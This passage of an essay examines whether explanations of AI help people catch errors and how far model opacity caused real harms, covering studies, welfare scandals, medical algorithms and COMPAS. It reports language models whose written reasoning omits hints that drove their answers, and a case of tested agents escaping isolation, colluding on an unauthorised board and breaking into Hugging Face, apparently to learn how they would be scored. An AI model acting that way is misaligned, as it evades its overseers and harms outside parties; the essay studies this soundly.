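Even a true explanation is of limited use if people do not notice the mistakes it reveals. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps over chest X-rays.

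Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), an ordinary model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps, a difference that could have been due to chance.

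A full and accurate view of the model may not help either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But when the model badly overpriced an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the formula were less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers thought the extra information had probably distracted them from the apartment itself.

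Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, such as judging whether a review was favourable and answering questions from a law school admission test. People did better with the AI's advice than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

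Written explanations from a language model had much the same effect. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants also saw its reasons, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

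Simple explanations have shown little benefit for experts either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for patients shown on a screen. AI suggestions influenced them no more with an explanation than without one. Whether the explanations changed a doctor's prescriptions was unrelated to how useful that doctor said they were, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to test explanations.

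Explanations have helped in some studies. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. Radiologists who received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were barely more accurate than those without AI. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63–80% of cases.

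The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and in 25–31% with the bare diagnosis. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 80%. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, so much of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice.

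Explanations are more likely to help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In a hard maze, tracing a suggested path to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than finding a way out, and people who were shown a path accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves, explanations made little difference.

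In fact-checking, a reader can also compare an explanation with the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people did not rely on wrong advice more when explanations identified relevant passages and showed how they bore on the verdict than when there were no explanations. That is better than the usual result, but it shows only that the explanations did no harm. One participant quoted in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did find explanations useful: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

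But people can misjudge evidence too. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the program's citations supported its answer. When the physician was right at first and the program was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the errors that seemed well supported may have been harder to spot.

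Lawyers face the same difficulty. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal AI tools that cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the error, but reading the whole case uses up much of the time the tool saved.

### The reasons language models give

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer that reads like a person's account of how they reached a decision. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when its stated reasons did determine the answer.

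One way to test faithfulness is to influence a model's answer in a known way and see whether its explanation mentions the influence. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they put worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) before a multiple-choice question. The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

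Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, and a model can use a hint without much reasoning, so the rates may be different for harder work.

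In another test, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model finish. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably did not depend on the steps they had changed or removed. The answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever did on others.

Researchers can also compare the method a model says it used with the computation inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that its last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was correct and the explanation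 was plausible, but the network had used a different method.

These tests show that a model's account can leave out something decisive. Written reasoning still has some value, because when a model can't solve a problem without working through it in text, its answer has to depend on at least some of that text. However, developers are finding that newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

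Krishnan distinguishes the cause of an output from a justification for it, and how much unfaithful reasons matter depends on which of these someone needs. If a model gives a sound argument for a diagnosis, a doctor can check the argument against the patient's scans, so it makes little difference whether the model reached the diagnosis that way. But a borrower who has been refused a loan needs the real cause, because a plausible but false one could lead her to spend months paying off the wrong debt.

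### Training, design and time to think

Some researchers reply that deference is a habit people can unlearn, and experience does seem to help. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still went wrong more than half the time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led people who had not used AI before to accept a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people who had. With bar charts, however, people who had used AI before accepted a wrong suggestion 59% of the time.

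Formal training has a weaker record. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, which was clearly not enough, though they might have done even worse without it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students who had been given a lecture on the limits of AI still could not reliably tell when the AI's influence was helping or harming them.

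Warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had heard that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed. People may learn more from encountering errors than from being warned about them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Indian law students who had repeatedly met invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had met none. These are self-ratings, though, and careful students may simply find more invented citations.

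Changing the order of work might help more than a lecture. Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so companies that sell such software have a reason to leave them out.

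Deciding before seeing a program's answer does not fully protect people from accepting its mistakes. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answers first, but still abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the program was wrong.

Thinking also takes time that an employer may have hoped to save. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, which is more than a busy clinic would usually allow. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the British readers spent 25 seconds on a mammogram with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on one with four or more. Nine extra seconds would add 15 minutes to every hundred mammograms.

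People may learn when to distrust a system if they find out whether its answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. When participants received both explanations and feedback on results, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When participants received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse. These were different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve their accuracy, although 20 answers may be too few to learn from. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

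The officer who reviews the bank's refusals has almost no chance to learn this way, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The bank could at least measure how well she catches errors by taking old applications with known outcomes, giving them deliberately wrong scores, and mixing them in with the new ones. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

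## Cases of harm, and how far opacity was to blame

In experiments with planted errors, people miss many of a program's mistakes. These experiments don't show how much damage such mistakes do outside a study, or whether understanding the program would have limited the damage. The best evidence on both questions comes from systems that governments, hospitals and companies have used.

News reports often blame a "black box" when an AI system does harm. To test that explanation, it helps to ask what went wrong, who could not see what, and whether understanding the system would have prevented the harm, ended it sooner or revealed it.

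The bank's loan network shows why opacity can be more to blame in some cases than in others. If the network refuses reliable borrowers because they have recently moved, an engineer who could read it would find the rule and remove it. But if the bank also seizes a customer's house after one late payment, reading the network would not help her much, even if the network picked out her account for review.

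Any answer to the last question is partly guesswork, because it concerns something that did not happen. An answer is better supported where an inquiry has established who knew what, and when.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. The share ranges from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income ones. The tax authority pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. When an application scored high, the authority stopped the parent's payments and an official investigated.

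One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. The model was also "self-learning", meaning it adjusted itself from experience without a programmer writing each change. The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which of their papers were wrong or missing often got no answer, and journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model either.

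If a parent had left a signature off a contract or not paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim all the benefits she had received. A parent who received €10,000 and underpaid her share by €200 could owe the full €10,000. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed, without checking, that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments.

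The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes, and marriages broke up under the strain. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 people had come forward as victims.

The model helped to choose whom to investigate, but the penalties for small mistakes came from the rules and the officials who applied them. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports the case of Chermaine Leysner, who was told in 2012, before the model existed, to repay several years of benefits. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Amnesty International itself does not attribute all the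 harm to the model.

The model does help explain who suffered. If the authority had chosen applications at random, the same penalties would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch citizenship. Secrecy hid this discrimination for years, but exposing it required no better understanding of neural networks. The people who built the model had a list of its inputs, and anyone who saw that list could have objected to the citizenship field. In July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on the use of nationality.

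Removing the nationality field might not have been enough, because something like a postcode can act as a proxy for nationality in a model. To check for this, someone would have had to compare the scores of different groups, which requires access to the model but not the ability to read its inner workings.

Better information would also have helped individual parents. A mother who knew that the problem was a missing signature could have supplied one, or at least told a court what she was contesting. She needed to know why the official had penalised her more than why the model had flagged her. Even so, four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and those in charge still took years to acknowledge the scale of the scandal.

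### The algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients with complicated illnesses need extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used tool at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% for the program of extra help, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

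Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the threshold for automatic selection. When the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black ones, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Race was not one of the algorithm's inputs. The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and its users treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Suppose two people have the same diabetes and heart disease, but one has better access to doctors and runs up $9,000 in bills while the other runs up $7,000. An accurate forecast of costs will give the first a higher score, and if the cut-off is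 $8,000, only the first will get extra help.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed this, since the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Reading its weights would not have helped much either, since a reader would probably have found sensible predictors of medical bills, such as past admissions and prescriptions. The fault lay in the choice of what to predict, which people made before training began.

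The algorithm's developer knew that it predicted costs. The researchers discovered the disparity by comparing the algorithm's scores with the same patients' medical records, and hardly anyone else outside the company had both. They told the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the disparity by 84%.

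Doctors could have corrected the scores of patients they knew, but the study found that they undid only a small part of the bias. This fits premise 4, although a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that shows up only across thousands of patients.

A modest understanding of the score would have prevented this harm. Somebody needed to ask what it measured and whether that was what the hospital wanted to know. The size of the harm remains uncertain, because the study counted the patients whom a fairer score would have selected but did not measure how much worse their health became without the extra help.

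### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is one of the main causes of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model to warn doctors which patients were at risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive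 results were correct.

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all hospital patients. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since it picked out only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. The study measured the alarm's accuracy, not its effect on patients, so it does not show how many people were harmed. But false alarms take up nurses' and doctors' time, and staff who hear too many may start to ignore them.

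One likely cause was that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor, a detail reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's warnings relied partly on what doctors already suspected. The paper also mentions that Epic had judged the model against outcomes that were not based on clinical criteria, and that the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

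This first version was a logistic regression, in form a fairly readable weighted sum, but hospitals could not read it because it belonged to Epic. If the company had published the factors and weights, a doctor might have quickly spotted the problem with antibiotics. Hospitals could also have used their own patient records to test the model, but Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly start using such tools without doing so.

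What happened next makes it harder to blame technical opacity. Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Such a model is usually much harder to follow than a weighted sum. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems:

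| | Version 1 (weighted sum) | Version 2 (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The less readable model was better at every site, but its complexity may not be the reason. Epic had also dealt with earlier faults in the method and let each hospital tune the new version to its own patients.

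Version 2 still raises many false alarms, mostly because sepsis is rare. Among 1,000 patients, 35 of whom develop sepsis, an alarm that catches 60% of cases would find 21. If it also went off for 6% of the other 965 patients, it would add 58 false alarms, and only about one flagged patient in four would have sepsis. Those are roughly the figures at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Hospitals that want to catch cases within the next 12 hours get between 21 and 35 alerts for each real one. A full account of the model's trees would not change these numbers.

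Testing at one hospital is also a poor guide to the settings another will need. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more cases. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and this left out 30% of patients with sepsis at Michigan.

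In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of these organisations may have found that it worked well enough for them. But secrecy can't explain why hospitals kept using the model after medical journals had published its weaknesses.

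### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm on the same scale as the Dutch scandal, but its rule was easy to understand. People who received unemployment and other benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because the amount they could claim depended on it. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much every fortnight.

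Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. The system would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The government would then demand A$5,850 that she did not owe.

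Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same all year, and people whose income varies are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Officials had used averages before, but staff normally looked into a case first. The new scheme required recipients to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

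In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The claims averaged about A$4,100 per person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

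People who received the letters often could not tell how the government had calculated the sum, but officials knew the method. Lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way might not be lawful, and the Royal Commission found that the proposal put to the cabinet did not mention the problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to a higher one, so the public did not see the rulings. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

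The opacity in Robodebt was institutional. Publishing the legal advice in 2015 might well have stopped the scheme before it sent out most of its letters, but the calculation itself needed no technical explanation. Robodebt is a useful comparison for the Dutch case because it shows that a government can wrongly demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without using a learned model, if it reverses the burden of proof and ignores those who object.

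### Insurers and nH Predict

The courts have yet to settle a dispute over American health insurance that depends on whether people deferred to a model called nH Predict. The model compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, makes the model, and Humana, another large insurer, has also used it.

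Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

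If that is right, the main failure had little to do with how the program worked. An employee may know that a prediction is wrong for a particular patient and still follow it to keep her job. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide what it will cover.

The best-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, comes from the lawsuit and covers only denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed, and around 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 denials, that means 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with 99,800 denials never reviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far lower than 90%. It could still be large, because very old and sick people may not appeal even when the denial was wrong.

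Reversals are also common for private Medicare plans in general. Potter reports that these plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. A high rate of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence about this program. A Senate investigation provides a more useful comparison, finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Other changes at UnitedHealth may have contributed to the increase.

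The lawsuit now rests on contract law. UnitedHealth promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke this promise. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The court did not require the company to disclose the source code, data or rules, because it did not think they mattered to the contract claims. The court may be able to decide who made the decisions without anyone outside the company ever learning how the program makes its predictions.

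A ruling is some way off. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers, and set December 2027 as the deadline for the case to be ready for trial. In August the two sides were still arguing over evidence and whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs say in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that UnitedHealth raised this defence more than a year too late.

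A similar case against Humana is under way in Kentucky, where the parties filed a *Joint Status Report* (2026) in July. A judge has let the customers' class action claims go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI*. Humana argues in a *Rule 26f Report* (2025) that the court would have to examine each person's medical records and nH Predict results to find out who, if anyone, was harmed. This argument has some merit, because a wrong prediction harms a patient only if the insurer acted on it and the patient needed the care. But having to examine each case individually makes it very expensive to establish how much harm a widely used program has done.

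### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

What went wrong is still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

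Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. Military secrecy, rather than the difficulty of interpreting a neural network, may have kept him from finding out.

If old intelligence was the cause, a model that everyone understood could have produced the same target from the same records. To catch the error, the people checking it would have needed to know how old the information was and have time to look for something newer. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once and may have prepared some long before, so this is not the time anyone spent on each. Still, it is the kind of pace at which Wiener feared people would be too slow to step in.

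### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

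METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI would score them. A developer who made the obvious guess, that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, would try to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better. That would do little about agents that are looking for the scoring method.

This case comes closest to the worry behind premise 3. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its agents could do, and the agents did something the test was not supposed to allow. A reliable way to read their aims from their internal activity might have warned the company in advance. Instead, METR had to infer their motives afterwards from what they had done and written. That evidence is limited because a model's stated reasons may leave out what actually drove it, so "seemed" is the right word for METR's conclusion.

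There were also simpler failures, since the agents could communicate when they were meant to be isolated and could reach another company's systems. Stronger barriers would have prevented the break-in regardless of the agents' goals. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. If the state is right, people could have seen the danger without understanding the agents' inner workings.

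### Which harms to blame on opacity

Opacity directly caused some of the harm to Dutch parents. They could not correct or contest a decision when the authority would not tell them what was wrong, and some must have paid money they could have shown they did not owe. Robodebt's victims were in a similar position when they received a demand with no clear account of where the figure came from. In both countries, people needed a true and specific reason from an official. Opacity may also have been a direct cause of the attack on Hugging Face, if knowing the agents' aims would have led OpenAI to stop the test.

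More often, opacity hid a harm that had another cause or allowed it to continue. Dutch officials put citizenship into the risk model, and secrecy protected that choice for years. The health algorithm steered help away from Black patients because its developer had chosen to predict costs, and outsiders rarely had the data to notice. Epic's first sepsis model was weak from the start, but the Michigan study didn't appear for three years. The Australian government kept its legal advice secret while the debts accumulated.

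Opacity had little to do with the severity of the Dutch penalties, the false assumption behind Robodebt, or the decision of some hospitals to keep using the old sepsis model after 2021. People knew about these problems, or could easily have known, but did not act. The nH Predict and Minab cases can't be classified until a court or an inquiry establishes what part the software played.

The four older cases therefore support the argument about opaque models less than is often assumed. They are good evidence for premise 2, because organisations adopted systems that they had not examined, and for premise 4, because officials and doctors did not correct the results. They are much weaker evidence for premise 1. The harm continued because of secrecy, poor testing and indifference, not because experts with full access to a model could not work out what it did.

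### The harms that nobody has found

This list is not a fair sample, however, because the way cases get onto it favours those results. Investigators can find a fault if it lies in a named input, such as a citizenship field, or in a rule that fits on one line. They have a much harder time finding a fault that is spread across thousands of weights and affects people who have nothing obvious in common. If technical opacity does serious harm, much of that harm will be missing from the record.

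Suppose the bank's network refuses loans to 100,000 people a year, 2,000 of whom would have repaid. Those 2,000 people don't know about one another, and the bank never learns of its mistakes. There is no scandal, lawsuit or inquiry, though the harm to them may be considerable. Researchers studying pneumonia patients learned of their network's likely fault only because they had also trained a readable model on the same data.

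Getting access to a system can take years. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model file and code of one system that a European city used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists could examine COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, because a county in Florida released its records. Private companies seldom have to release such material.

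The list may exaggerate the role of AI in another way. Reporters have good reason to look for an algorithm when something goes wrong, because algorithms interest readers, and a company or minister may prefer to blame software. Opaque systems that work well get little attention, as do bureaucratic errors that involve no software. These cases therefore cannot show whether opaque models do more harm per decision than readable models or people do. To find out, auditors would have to examine a random sample of systems in use, including many that nobody has complained about.

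## Whether readable models can replace opaque ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models people can read can perform as well as opaque ones for many of the most important decisions. If a bank could choose borrowers just as well with a readable model, premise 1 would not matter to the bank, because it would understand the model as soon as it had built it.

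### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that nobody should trust the explanations that a separate program produces for an opaque model, or a model that people know only through such explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it to make their decisions and would not need the model. If it matches only some of the time, people cannot tell when to believe it. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about one applicant in ten, and a refused applicant cannot know whether it is wrong about her.

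She also claims that for many high-stakes decisions, a model simple enough to read is as accurate as the best opaque one. People who make those decisions should therefore use the readable model.

Rudin's argument about explanations is too strong. People sensibly rely on medical tests that are wrong one time in ten, if they know the error rate and can tolerate the mistakes. A narrow explanation can also be true without replacing the model. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have accepted her with $5,000 less debt, it can check this by rerunning the model with the lower figure. Rudin objects that several changes might have worked, and that the bank does not know which would be easiest for her. That makes the explanation incomplete, but she can still believe it.

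Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both correlated with race in American data. A program built to explain the model might reproduce most of its predictions with a rule based on race, even though the model never used race.

The case for readable models depends mostly on whether they are as accurate as opaque ones. If a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to use an opaque one, however good the explanations of it are. If it is less accurate, people have to weigh the extra mistakes against the benefits of readability. Rudin's best-known evidence comes from the American courts.

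### COMPAS and the dispute over its errors

COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reports that the program used 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Some are about past arrests, while others ask whether a parent ever went to prison or whether the defendant agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal". None asks about race. The program scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is low risk, 5–7 is medium and 8–10 is high.

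COMPAS is opaque because Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the answers, not because the formula is complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the formula if the company published it.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, compares the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over the next two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black people and 48% of white people as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

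Northpointe rejected the analysis, and so did Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which used the same data and found that black and white defendants with the same rating were arrested again at similar rates. Among defendants with a high rating, 75% of black defendants and 73% of white defendants were arrested again, compared with 35% and 29% among those with a low rating.

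Both sets of figures can be right, because the share of people with a new arrest was 52% among black defendants and 39% among white ones. Under a hypothetical score, 60% of people rated high and 30% of people rated low have a new arrest, whichever group they belong to. If 600 people in a group of 1,000 are rated high, 240 of them have no new arrest, as do 280 of the 400 rated low. The score has then wrongly rated high 240 of the 520 people with no new arrest, or 46%. If only 300 people in another group of 1,000 are rated high, the share is 120 out of 610, or 20%. A given rating corresponds to the same chance of a new arrest in both groups, but people with no new arrest are more than twice as likely to be rated high in the first group.

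Publishing the formula would not have settled which kind of equality matters more, but it would have let anyone check another of ProPublica's claims, that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. The journalists got this figure by fitting their own statistical model to the scores. Rudin thinks COMPAS combines its factors in a way their model did not allow for, so the remaining difference may not have been due to race.

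### The Loomis case

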